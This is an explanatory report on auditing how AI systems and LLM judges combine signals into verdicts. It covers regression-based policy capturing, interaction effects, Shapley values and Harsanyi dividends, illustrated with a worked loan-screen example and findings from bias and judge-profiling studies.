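# Auditing how AI systems combine many signals into one overall judgement

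## Signals, aggregation rules and verdicts

Many AI systems combine several pieces of information about a case into one overall judgement. A bank's software uses an applicant's income and repayment record to calculate a credit score. A language model compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Often nobody wrote down the rule for combining the information, because a neural network learned it in training, and its engineers cannot find it by reading the code. Auditing such a system means working out what the rule is and whether the system should use it.

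In this report, a signal is one piece of information that bears on the judgement, such as a repayment record, a symptom or a mark for grammar. The verdict is the single overall output, which may be a score, a choice between options, or a yes or no. The aggregation rule is the function that takes the signals to the verdict, and a system can have one that nobody wrote. The weight of a signal is how much the verdict moves when that signal changes and the others stay fixed. Two signals interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

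### Machines that give verdicts

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades or compares answers, usually those of other models. According to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), such judges now score benchmark outputs and supply training rewards. A training reward is a number that a model learns to increase during training, so a flaw in the judge's aggregation rule can affect how the trained model behaves.

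Most of these judges work from a rubric, a written list of the criteria they must apply, with or without weights. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) traces the idea to educational measurement, where rubrics were used to make teachers' tacit sense of quality reproducible. A rubric can require one overall score or a separate score for each criterion (a criterion score). *Autorubric* (2026), which describes a software framework for rubric-based grading, calls the first kind holistic and the second analytic.

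*LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, combines criterion scores with an explicit formula. An LLM judge marks each criterion pass or fail, and the overall score is the total weight of the passed criteria divided by the total weight of all criteria. Human annotators chose the weights. A report that passes criteria of weight 3 and 1 and fails one of weight 2 scores 4/6, or 0.67. Anyone can check this calculation, but each pass or fail is itself a judgement that the LLM reached by combining whatever it found in the report. When a judge gives only an overall score, all the combining happens inside the network. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) criticises both LLM judges and reward models, which are networks trained on human preferences to score answers, for collapsing many qualities into one opaque number.

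A newer kind of machine judge, the "decision model", returns probabilities over a fixed set of permitted answers and writes no text. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three LLM judges on 5,003 human-labelled pairs of a submission and a criterion. The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much, and each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. The more worrying result for an auditor is that where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its answer, whereas independent errors would have produced about 50%. Agreement between two machine judges is therefore poor evidence that either is judging well.

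### Kinds of aggregation rule

A lender might judge a loan applicant on three yes/no signals: sufficient income (I), a good repayment history (H) and low debt (D). Each letter equals 1 if the applicant meets that condition and 0 if not.

The most familiar rule is the weighted sum, for instance

score = 20·I + 20·H + 10·D.

In a weighted sum, each signal adds its own points regardless of the others. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) writes the standard rubric score this way, with weights that add up to 1, and lists its uses as ranking answers, selecting training data and rewarding a model in training. A weighted sum is compensatory, meaning that strength on some signals can make up for weakness on another. Here, an applicant with a bad repayment history can still get 30 points out of 50.

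A veto closes off that route:

score = H·(30·I + 20·D).

Under a veto rule for credit scoring, an applicant without a good repayment history scores zero, whatever their income. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) proposes a similar rule for picking among candidate answers to reasoning questions, in which evidence checks come first and an LLM judge's score cannot override them. The paper bases its case partly on a test in which the judge, when free to choose any candidate, did 10 percentage points worse than a majority vote among the candidates. That test had only 30 questions, so the gap was three questions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the judge, again free to choose, did one percentage point better than the vote.

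Under a strict priority order, the system compares two applicants on the most important signal and looks at the next one only to break a tie. If the order is H, then I, then D, the formula

score = 4·H + 2·I + 1·D

yields exactly the same ranking, because each weight is larger than all the later weights together. Dieckmann, Dippold and Dietrich (2009), in *Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences*, state this condition, and it is awkward for auditors: a weighted sum can match every verdict of a system that never added anything up. In practice the match is often worse, since simulations that they cite found estimated weighted sums falling short when choices really did follow a priority order. Their own experiment asked 142 people to rate and rank skiing jackets. The weighted sum predicted new choices better overall, yet a considerable minority of the participants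 fitted a priority order better. Even on one simple task, different judges seem to use different rules.

The last kind pays out only when two signals occur together:

score = 50·I·H.

Neither income nor repayment history improves an applicant's result on its own. An auditor who starts from an applicant with neither, and adds each signal separately, will therefore see no effect from any of them.

### The loan screen

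The rest of this report uses the example of a loan screen that takes three signals, which are income, repayment history and low debt. It computes a weighted sum, adds a bonus if an applicant has both income and repayment history, and approves applicants who score at least 50 points. An applicant gets 0 points with none of the signals, 10 with income alone, 20 with repayment history alone and 60 with both. Low debt never changes the score.

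| Income (I) | Repayment history (H) | Low debt (D) | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | refuse |
| no | no | yes | 0 | refuse |
| yes | no | no | 10 | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | 10 | refuse |
| no | yes | no | 20 | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | 20 | refuse |
| yes | yes | no | 60 | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | 60 | approve |

The score is 10·I + 20·H + 30·I·H, where I is income and H is repayment history. Income alone adds 10 and repayment history alone adds 20, but the two together add 60 because their interaction adds another 30.

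The weight of income depends on the applicant's repayment history. Income is worth 10 points to an applicant with a poor history and 40 to one with a good history, and neither figure is more correct. Shapley values are one way to average them. Psychologists encountered the same problem long ago. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Brunswik's Lens Model* that when signals do not simply add up, the importance of a single signal may be difficult or impossible to assess.

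The yes/no verdict gives an auditor even less information. A plain weighted sum of 25·I + 25·H, with the same pass mark of 50, approves the same two profiles and refuses the same six, so an auditor who sees only the verdicts cannot tell whether there is an interaction. With the scores, the auditor can find it by subtraction.

The screen is invented, but researchers give language models very similar cases. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that asks the model to act as a bank's credit evaluator and assess an applicant for a $10,000 loan. The applicant earns $50,000 a year, pays $500 a month on existing debts, has a credit score of 680 and has not missed a payment in five years. The model must answer with a number from 0 to 100. The requests differed only in the applicant's age, race, gender, citizenship and education,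 so any systematic difference in the scores comes from the weight the model gives those attributes.

### Three questions for an auditor

People confuse three questions about a system: what rule it follows, whether that is the declared rule, and whether it is a good rule. The loan screen shows how they differ. The rule it follows is the formula above. Suppose the bank's published policy promises that low debt counts in an applicant's favour. The formula is then not the declared rule, because it gives low debt a weight of zero. Whether it is a good rule depends on whether low debt predicts repayment and on what the law and ordinary fairness require of a lender, and the table of verdicts contains no information about either.

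*Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) uses regression on verdicts to estimate the weights behind an organisation's past decisions and behind a language model's decisions on the same cases. It then compares the two sets of weights on a scale where 1 means the same relative weights, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. On 1,000 fair-trial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.84 against the court and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano scored −0.21. On a German consumer-credit dataset, all five models tested scored between −0.25 and 0.06. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of the applicants a good risk and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68% a good risk, but their accuracy differed by only about four points, so accuracy alone would not have shown how differently they judged applicants.

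The credit data also shows that the second and third questions are distinct. The historical decisions put a relative weight of 0.16 on personal status and sex and 0.13 on being a foreign worker, close to the 0.17 on length of employment. The language models initially gave both attributes less weight than the bank had. They failed to follow the bank's rule, but on this point their departure from it was probably an improvement. All these weights are rough because they come from formulas without interactions, and the court's formula distinguished violations from non-violations only moderately well (0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

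### Reading a signal and using it

An AI system can reach a wrong verdict on a loan because it mistakes a record full of missed payments for a clean one, or because it reads the record correctly but gives it too little weight. Someone who sees only the verdict can't tell these errors apart, but they need different repairs. Misreading the record calls for better documents or better extraction, while misweighting it calls for a change to the aggregation rule.

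*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tests separately whether a model can identify the more reliable source and whether it uses that reliability when choosing what to believe. In each scenario, two sources disagree about a fact, and one has the better track record. The model says which source has been more reliable in one request, and chooses which claim to support in another, with no memory of the first. The experimenters then swap the track records and measure how far the choices shift. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the records moved its choices by 0.0 percentage points. GPT-6 Sol identified it 100% of the time, and its choices reversed completely after the swap. GPT-5.4 also identified it every time, but its choices depended more on whether the reports rested on independent evidence. Varying that independence moved them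 by 70.2 points, compared with 6.3 for swapping the track records.

Reading failures also occurred, mostly in small models. Qwen3.5-4B identified the better source in 19% of cases, but it gave valid replies less than half the time, so trouble with the format may explain part of the low score. The choices in this test have no right answer by design. A shift of zero therefore shows that a model disregards track records, and whether that is a fault depends on the rule it was meant to follow. A correct answer to a direct question also doesn't prove that the model used that fact when choosing.

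### Origins in the psychology of judgement

Psychologists studied this problem first, with people as the opaque judges. Egon Brunswik's lens model describes someone who must use signals, or "cues", to infer something they cannot observe, such as tomorrow's weather or a patient's intelligence. Kaufmann and colleagues credit the first version of the model to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider. The strength of a cue's connection to the truth is its ecological validity, and the strength of its connection to the person's judgement is its utilisation. Someone who relies heavily on a cue with no validity is using a bad rule, even if they apply it consistently.

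Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, applied the model to clinical judgement in a 1955 study, described in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018). Ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and the estimates had a median correlation of 0.47 with the patients' IQ scores. Hammond fitted a weighted sum of four Rorschach cues to each clinician's estimates for half the patients. For the other half, the weighted sum's predictions had a median correlation of 0.85 with the clinician's own estimates. Some clinicians used invalid cues and others neglected valid ones. The study began "policy capturing", which means working out a judge's weights from the judge's verdicts.

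An equation from 1964 splits a judge's accuracy into parts:

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

Here r is the correlation between judgements and truth, Rₑ is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth, and Rₛ is how well a weighted sum predicts the judgements. G is the correlation between those two predictions, so it measures whether the judge weights the cues according to how they relate to the truth. C is any agreement that the weighted sums miss. *Represented but misread* (2026) applied the equation to language models judging the authorship of 300 short chat messages. For most models that had been through post-training (the tuning that follows a model's initial training on text), G was negative, for example −0.58 for Gemma 3 12B, which means they used the cues backwards. When the task was to spot deceptive reviews, the post-trained models all treated length and detail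 as signs of truthfulness, though these had almost no relation to the truth, and ignored first-person pronouns, the most valid single cue.

Policy capturing can recover weights only for signals that someone thought to measure. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 29,347 ratings that people gave to AI answers. The accompanying survey of preferences did not mention length, formatting or refusal wording, yet these were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures of the qualities the survey covered.

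Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, avoided that problem by giving his judges only a fixed set of numbers, but he warned that even a formula that predicts every judgement does not show that anyone has discovered the mental process. For example, if a judge's verdicts fit X + Y, they fit √(X² + 2XY + Y²) just as well, because the two are equal for positive numbers, so no one can tell from the verdicts which formula the judge used. He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where calcite and aragonite share a chemical formula but differ in crystal structure.

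One psychologist in Hoffman's paper explained that he read certain test scales in pairs. A formula that included those pairs correlated 0.88 with his verdicts, while a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. Hoffman noted that this was a sample of one, and by his own argument the result could not show that the psychologist was only adding weighted scores. Hammond and his colleagues were less cautious in 1964, when they wrote that clinicians' inferences were nearly identical to multiple regression "both in function and in content". Dhami and Mumpower report that by 1996 Hammond counted his emphasis on regression among his mistakes.

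## Estimating weights from verdicts

Policy capturing works on an AI system much as it worked on Hammond's clinicians. The auditor fits the weights that best reproduce the system's verdicts, which requires no access to its code or internal states. The method is easier to use with a language model than with a person, since the model can judge thousands of cases and each request can start afresh.

### The procedure

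The auditor first lists the signals that might affect the verdict. For the loan screen they are income (I), repayment history (H) and low debt (D). The list should also include signals that are not supposed to count, such as an applicant's name.

The auditor next builds cases in which the signals vary independently, so that knowing one signal gives no information about the others. Three yes/no signals make only eight combinations, so the auditor can use them all. The system then judges each case in a separate request, with the same wording each time.

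Regression turns the verdicts into weights. When the verdict is a score, a linear regression looks for the numbers b, w₁, w₂ and w₃ in

score ≈ b + w₁·I + w₂·H + w₃·D

that make the total of the squared errors as small as possible. The intercept b is the predicted score of an applicant with none of the signals. When the verdict is a yes or no, or a choice between two answers, the usual tool is logistic regression, which predicts a probability:

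Pr(approve) = σ(b + w₁·I + w₂·H + w₃·D), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. A weight of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of approval, because e^0.7 is about 2. If some weighted sum separates all the approvals from all the refusals, as one does for the loan screen, larger weights always fit slightly better and the estimates grow without limit. Analysts prevent this with regularisation, a penalty on large weights, so the size of the fitted weights depends partly on how strong a penalty they choose.

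A formula with many signals can also fit chance patterns in the data, so the auditor keeps some cases out of the regression and checks how well the formula predicts them. *Represented but misread* used a formula based on text properties to predict who had written each of 300 short messages. Its predictions correlated 0.56 with the truth on the messages used to fit it, but only 0.40 under cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the formula to nine tenths of the data and tests it on the remaining tenth. This formula predicted authorship, not a judge's verdicts, but formulas fitted to verdicts do worse on new cases for the same reason. The auditor should also compare the formula with a trivial guess. If a system approves 90% of applicants, a formula that always predicts approval is right 90% of the time.

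The last step is to measure consistency. Submitting the same cases again shows how often the system changes its verdict when the case hasn't changed. Splitting the cases into two random halves, fitting each half separately and correlating the two sets of weights shows how much of the weights is noise. Small samples tend to give inconsistent weights. Chen and colleagues, whose data on ratings of AI answers had a median of six conversations per person, estimated individual people's weights poorly. Information about the person improved the prediction of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger model fitted to everyone together improved it by 1.11.

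An audit that finds no effect also needs to check whether it could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five language models on hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. They also planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and ran the same analysis. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08. The margin of error for the smaller estimate included zero, so the audit could have missed a bias that small.

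### Designed cases and existing records

A factorial design uses every combination of the signals. Vohra and Ravikiran paired each of 12 applicant profiles per field with the same 40 names, which made 480 applications per field. A difference between names therefore could not come from the profiles.

In side-by-side ranking, the models ranked four copies of one application equal every time when the copies differed only in the name, only in a hobby or only in the neighbourhood. These ties left no variation for a regression to explain, so the researchers also compared applications of different quality. They balanced the set so that each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and at each place in the list, which also let them measure the weight of list position. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049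 for the largest demographic effect. The difference between those two effects was within the margin of error.

Full factorial designs soon become too large. Ten signals with three possible values each make 59,049 combinations. In a conjoint experiment, a method now common in political science, researchers draw the values of each profile at random and usually ask for a choice between profiles. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) explains that there are too many combinations to estimate the effect of each one, so researchers estimate an average effect for each attribute.

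That average is called the average marginal component effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the change in the probability that someone chooses a profile when one attribute changes and the others stay fixed, averaged over the joint distribution of those other attributes. The same calculation applies to the loan screen's approvals. Sufficient income turns a refusal into an approval only for applicants with a good repayment history, so if half the applicants have one, the effect of income is 0.5. The effect of repayment history is also 0.5 if half the applicants have sufficient income, and the effect of low debt is 0.

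Weights fitted to choices have no natural unit, but dividing a feature's weight by the weight of price gives the amount of money the model would trade for that feature. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave language models choices between travel options and fitted a multinomial logit, which is logistic regression for choices among several options. If a view had a weight of 0.6 and each extra euro a weight of −0.02, for example, the view would be worth 30 euros. The larger models gave meaningful values, though with systematic deviations on particular attributes.

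Sometimes an auditor cannot submit cases and has only a file of past decisions. Chen and colleagues worked from such a file. In each conversation, up to four models had answered the same opening prompt and one person had rated all the answers, so comparing answers within a conversation removed differences between prompts and between raters. However, the researchers could not control which features appeared together in an answer.

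Existing records have one advantage over designed cases because they contain the mixture of cases the system actually receives. Varying signals independently can produce absurd applicants, such as someone with no income and a spotless record on a large mortgage, and a system may treat them strangely. Brunswik thought that experiments should preserve the natural mixture for this reason, which he called representative design. To learn what a signal does, an auditor should still use designed cases where possible, then use the records to check that the fitted formula also predicts ordinary verdicts.

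### An additive fit to the loan screen

The true score of the loan screen is 10·I + 20·H + 30·I·H. Suppose an auditor does not know this, submits all eight profiles once, and fits a weighted sum to the scores. The result is

fitted score = −7.5 + 25·I + 35·H + 0·D.

The 25 is the average of income's two values under the true rule, 10 and 40. Likewise, the 35 is the average of 20 and 50. Low debt makes no difference to either score, so four rows are enough to compare them.

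| Income | Repayment history | True score | Fitted score | True minus fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | −7.5 | +7.5 |
| yes | no | 10 | 17.5 | −7.5 |
| no | yes | 20 | 27.5 | −7.5 |
| yes | yes | 60 | 52.5 | +7.5 |

Over the eight profiles, the squared errors add up to 450, and the squared differences between the true scores and their mean add up to 4,150. The weighted sum therefore explains 1 − 450/4,150, or about 89%, of the variance. With the pass mark at 50, it also approves exactly the same applicants as the true rule. By the usual standards this is an excellent fit, even though the weighted sum has the wrong form.

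The fitted score is too low for applicants with both signals or neither, and too high for applicants with exactly one. Random noise would not produce that pattern, which suggests that the signals interact. An auditor who reports only the 89%, or only the perfect agreement on approvals, will miss it, so measuring an interaction requires a separate test.

### Signals that occur together

Now suppose the auditor has only the bank's records, and applicants in those records have a good repayment history exactly when they have low debt, so H and D are always equal. The auditor can use the regression to estimate their combined weight, 35 points, but not the weight of each. Weights of 35 and 0 fit the records as well as 0 and 35, or 20 and 15, and more records of the same kind would not help.

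The choice matters when a new kind of applicant arrives. For someone with sufficient income, a good history and high debt, the first pair of weights predicts a score of 52.5 and an approval, while the second predicts 17.5 and a refusal. Software with the usual form of regularisation will still produce an answer, splitting the total equally between the two signals because that minimises the penalty on squared weights. The auditor then sees about 17.5 for each and may believe that the bank rewards low debt.

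Partial overlap is less damaging. Suppose H and D agree for 90% of applicants, half of the applicants have each signal, and income is independent of both. Applicants with low debt then score 28 points more on average than those without it, although debt never enters the formula. A regression on all three signals still gives debt a weight of zero, because H and D differ for the other 10% of applicants. But that leaves fewer useful cases, so if the verdicts are noisy, the margin of error on the weights of H and D is about 1.7 times as large as it would be with independent signals.

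*Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* recommends using the raw regression weight to measure a signal's importance, because it should not depend on how the signals correlate. This weight is the expected change in the verdict per unit change in the signal. The researchers estimated weights from the judgements of 14 people under three patterns of correlation and found no significant change in the raw weights. That sample is small for a finding of no difference, and the argument also assumes that signals do not interact.

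Signals can become correlated by accident in a designed experiment. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions for a subset of their hiring cases, and the new wording seemed to produce a gap of −0.32 against applicants with Black names. In that subset, the applications under Black names happened to be weaker. Under the original wording, they had averaged 2.96 on a five-point scale, while the comparison group had averaged 3.39. When the researchers compared the names on the same applications, the gap shrank to −0.01.

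The signals in a piece of text overlap in subtler ways. Several people who report the same thing usually provide more independent evidence than one person does, but they may all be repeating a single source. *What Counts as Evidence?* varied such factors separately for 13 language models to find out which factors controlled a model's judgement when they conflicted.

### Twenty-one judges and 87 attributes

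*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied policy capturing to 21 LLM judges, which ranged from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Each judge chose the better answer in 50,013 pairs drawn from 17 public datasets. In separate requests, it also named the answer in each pair that had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, factual accuracy and humour. The researchers asked every attribute question twice, with the answers in opposite orders, which came to 182.7 million requests. An attribute judgement counted only if the judge named the same answer both times.

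The signals in the regression are the judge's own readings of the answers, so this design separates reading from weighting. The judges read the answers in fairly similar ways. Two judges agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner, and on 85.9% when they chose different winners. These figures exclude two small judges that picked whichever answer was shown second about 80% of the time. The other 19 judges split 8 to 11 over the better of two answers about home workout routines. All 19 found the second answer more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view on insight found the first more insightful. In a small study of 21 selected cases, seven human raters showed the same pattern, agreeing on 57.6% of overall choices and 92.8% of attribute comparisons.

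Figures from Cao and colleagues show that the 85.9% somewhat overstates agreement. It covers only comparisons on which both judges gave a stable answer, about 22% of those possible. With a single reading of each attribute, agreement between judges who chose different winners falls to 69.5%. Whether or not the judges chose the same winner, single readings agree 76.5% of the time and overall choices 76.7% when both are measured on the same pairs of answers, so the attributes no longer have an advantage. The judges made their overall choices in one order only, so the stability filter in the original comparison removed noise only from the attribute readings. Agreement is also weaker on some of the qualities that matter most. Across all 21 judges, when the winners differed, it was 91.5% for harmfulness but 66.0% for the correctness of the final answer and 64.2% for factual accuracy. The judges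 read clear differences the same way, but much of their disagreement about correctness still comes from reading the answers differently.

To estimate the weights, Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each judge:

Pr(judge prefers A) ≈ σ(b + w₁·d₁ + … + w₈₇·d₈₇).

Each d is +1 if the judge found more of that attribute in answer A, −1 if it found more in answer B, and 0 if the judge's reading was not stable. For the 19 retained judges, the formula predicted 82.2% of held-out choices on average.

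Each judge's weights were highly repeatable. The researchers fitted the weights separately on two halves of the data and corrected the correlation for the halved sample with the formula 2r/(1 + r), which gave reliabilities from 0.911 to 0.986. Weights from different judges had a mean correlation of only 0.609. Estimation error does not explain this gap, because the estimates correlated at 0.944 in a simulation where every judge had the same true weights. Differences in the judges' readings do not explain it either. When the researchers replaced each judge's readings with the majority reading and refitted the weights, the mean correlation between judges was 0.575 and the accuracy was almost unchanged at 82.0%. On these shared readings, Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions above correctness, and Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness.

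That repeatability required tens of thousands of pairs. It was much lower within single datasets, where the split-half correlation of the weights was 0.780 on the 4,000 pairs from MT-Bench and 0.193 on the 807 pairs from IF-RewardBench. A few hundred verdicts are therefore too few to estimate 87 weights reliably.

A more direct comparison used cases in which two judges both had stable readings on at least 20 attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when at least one reading conflicted. They may have weighted the attributes differently, or they may have differed on qualities outside the shared set. Disagreement fell to 7.5% when the researchers required 40 shared attributes, which is consistent with the second explanation, but this requirement also changed which cases they were comparing.

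### Changing the weights

If the difference lies in the weights, an engineer can change them without modifying the model. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute readings, ignored its overall choice, and fitted new weights to the reference labels in three quarters of each dataset. On the remaining quarter, average agreement with the reference labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved.

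One dataset accounts for much of that gain. In the sample from RM-Bench, the preferred answer was plain and the rejected one was long and heavily formatted, so length and formatting were almost enough to predict the label, and average agreement rose from 65.05% to 94.44%. Without RM-Bench, the mean gain was 3.99 percentage points. On JudgeBench, average agreement fell by 2.35 points, and agreement for Kimi K3, the largest judge, fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. In that case, the weighted sum evidently lost something useful in how the judge combined the attributes.

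The researchers also compared reweighting with two ordinary ways of adjusting a judge. One was fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the labels, and the other was a rubric that named the six attributes with the largest weights in a fit to the labels. The table gives each method's percentage agreement with the reference labels when it could use all the training labels.

| Judge | Unadapted | Rubric, 6 attributes | Reweighting, 6 attributes | Reweighting, 87 attributes | Fine-tuning |
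|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79 | 66.83 | 68.58 | 69.49 | 72.94 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74 | 68.14 | 70.94 | 71.58 | 73.50 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79 | 73.33 | 73.26 | 74.29 | 75.65 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.91 | 68.07 | 70.69 | 72.04 | 68.48 |

Fine-tuning won on three of the four judges when labels were plentiful. With only 256 labels per dataset, reweighting won on all four.

The most useful result for an auditor is that the rubrics improved every judge's agreement with the labels but did not reliably move its weights towards those the labels implied. On Qwen3.5-4B, agreement rose by three points, while the similarity between the judge's fitted weights and the target weights fell from 58.89 to 54.20, on a scale where 100 means the same relative weights. On all four judges, the original attribute readings also predicted the verdicts less well with the rubric. So a rubric can change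 what a judge reads, or how it combines what it reads, without giving it the intended weights. These rubrics left the relative importance of the criteria to the judge, so the experiment does not show what explicit weights would do.

Cao and colleagues say that their weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation. They left interactions between attributes out of their formula for simplicity, and acknowledge that a judge may combine attributes in other ways or weigh them differently from query to query. Asking the judge how it decided may not help. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), the attribute a model named matched the main driver in a fitted formula only 61.0% of the time.

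### Where fitted weights mislead

Leaving out a signal can distort the weights of the signals that remain. In the earlier example, where repayment history and low debt agree for 90% of applicants, a regression that omits repayment history assigns low debt a weight of 28. The bank then appears to reward low debt, and the formula predicts its scores fairly well. In a designed test with independent signals, low debt would correctly get a weight of zero, and the missing signal would appear only as unexplained variation in the scores. But auditors can't independently vary a property they haven't thought of, and an essay or a medical note has many properties.

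Overlap between signals can also make a weight look too small. Among the 87 attributes in *JudgeProfile*, depth had the smallest average weight. But the list also contained explanatory depth, level of detail, elaboration and breadth, so the regression could split the credit among several near-copies. The small weight therefore doesn't show that depth has little effect on LLM judges' verdicts.

Fitted weights depend on the cases as well as on the system. If income and repayment history are independent and a share p of the applicants have a good history, the additive fit gives income a weight of 10 + 30·p. That weight is 13 points when 10% of applicants have a good history and 37 when 90% do. Two auditors who test different applicants could therefore report these different weights for the same bank, even though both did the regression correctly. A signal that never varies in the test cases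 gets no weight, however much the system would react if it did.

A signal can also have a large weight but decide few cases. Harmfulness had the largest average weight in *JudgeProfile*, so it matters a great deal when a pair differs in it, but the 19 retained judges found a stable difference in only about 13% of the pairs. To learn what drives most verdicts, an auditor has to consider both a signal's weight and how often the signal differs within a pair.

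Finally, an average can hide a rule that changes from case to case. A different loan screen might add 20 points for low debt when the applicant has a salary and subtract 20 points when the applicant runs a business. With equal numbers of each, the fitted weight of low debt and its average marginal component effect are both zero, as they would be for a screen that ignores debt. An auditor can address this by estimating the effect separately within each group. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* describes a version of this that measures an attribute's effect only among profiles that share some other feature. This works if the auditor has guessed the right feature. If the rule depends on something nobody recorded, the auditor can't separate the two groups, and the weight stays at zero.

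## Finding signals that work only in combination

Fitted weights describe a system's average behaviour over many cases. To learn what produced one verdict, an auditor can remove that case's signals in every possible combination and record the score each time. This also reveals signals that matter only when they occur together, an effect that a plain weighted sum cannot represent.

### Taking one verdict apart

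Suppose the loan screen approves an applicant who has all three signals. To remove a signal, the auditor changes it from "yes" to "no". Let v(S) be the score when the applicant keeps only the signals in the set S. As before, the score is 0 with no signals, 10 with income alone, 20 with repayment history alone and 60 with both. The debt signal does not change any of these scores.

The AND interaction of a set of signals is the part of the score that appears only when all of them are present. Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi. Its formula is

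a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T),

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself, and |S| is the number of signals in S. For income and repayment history, this gives

a({I, H}) = v({I, H}) − v({I}) − v({H}) + v(∅) = 60 − 10 − 20 + 0 = 30.

The formula also gives 10 for income alone, 20 for repayment history alone and 0 for every set that includes low debt. All the formula's values add up to the applicant's 60 points.

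The Shapley value is a more common measure, and it gives one number per signal. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the applicant's signals one at a time, in random order, and noting how much each one raises the score when it arrives. A signal's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders:

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

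Here n is the number of signals, and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain signal i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the signals in S come before i.

Income is added before repayment history in three of the six possible orders. It adds 10 points in those orders and 40 in the other three, so its Shapley value is the average, 25. Repayment history adds 20 or 50, which averages to 35, and low debt always adds 0. These averages are also the weights in the additive fit to the eight profiles. The two methods agree whenever each interaction involves at most two signals.

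Shapley values divide each AND interaction equally among the signals in it. Income gets its own 10 points plus half of the interaction's 30, and repayment history gets its own 20 plus the other half. Someone who reads "income 25, repayment history 35" cannot tell that half of the applicant's score depends on having both. A screen that added 25 points for income and 35 for repayment history would produce the same Shapley values, but it would give an applicant with only a good repayment history 35 points instead of 20.

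The problem is worse with yes/no verdicts. The loan screen approves only applicants with both signals. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, income and repayment history each have a Shapley value of 0.5. A lenient screen that approved anyone with either signal would give them the same values. The AND interaction distinguishes the two rules because it is +1 when both signals are necessary and −1 when either is enough.

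A negative AND interaction is an awkward way to describe signals that can replace each other. Some researchers therefore add OR interactions, which contribute to the score when at least one signal in the set is present. Describing the lenient screen takes three AND terms (1, 1 and −1) but only one OR term.

### An audit of legal verdicts

In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues used AND and OR interactions to check whether language models reach legal verdicts for acceptable reasons. They posted an earlier version in 2024 as *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment*.

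For each legal case, two senior legal experts chose ten informative phrases. The researchers masked these phrases in all 1,024 possible combinations and left the rest of the text unchanged. For each combination, they recorded how strongly the model favoured its original verdict, measured by the log odds of the words in that verdict. They expressed each score as the sum of a starting value, AND effects and OR effects.

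A theorem in the paper guarantees that such a formula can match all 1,024 scores exactly, which is unsurprising because the formula has about 2,000 adjustable terms. It is more informative to test whether a few terms largely determine the scores. The researchers looked for the set of effects with the smallest total strength (size regardless of sign) and kept only those above a threshold. In one case, the 50 strongest effects averaged 0.078 and the other 2,000 or so averaged 0.005. The strong effects clearly stand out individually, but multiplying each average by the number of effects gives a total of about 10 for the weak ones, compared with 3.9 for the top 50.

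Sixteen legal experts and volunteers labelled each phrase relevant, irrelevant or forbidden by majority vote. Relevant phrases are direct reasons for the verdict, unlike irrelevant ones such as the time of day. Forbidden phrases should not influence the verdict, usually because they describe what somebody else did. An AND effect counts as reliable if its set includes at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. The researchers divided each OR effect equally among its phrases and counted the relevant phrases' portion as reliable. The reliable share is the strength of the reliable effects divided by the strength of all effects above the threshold.

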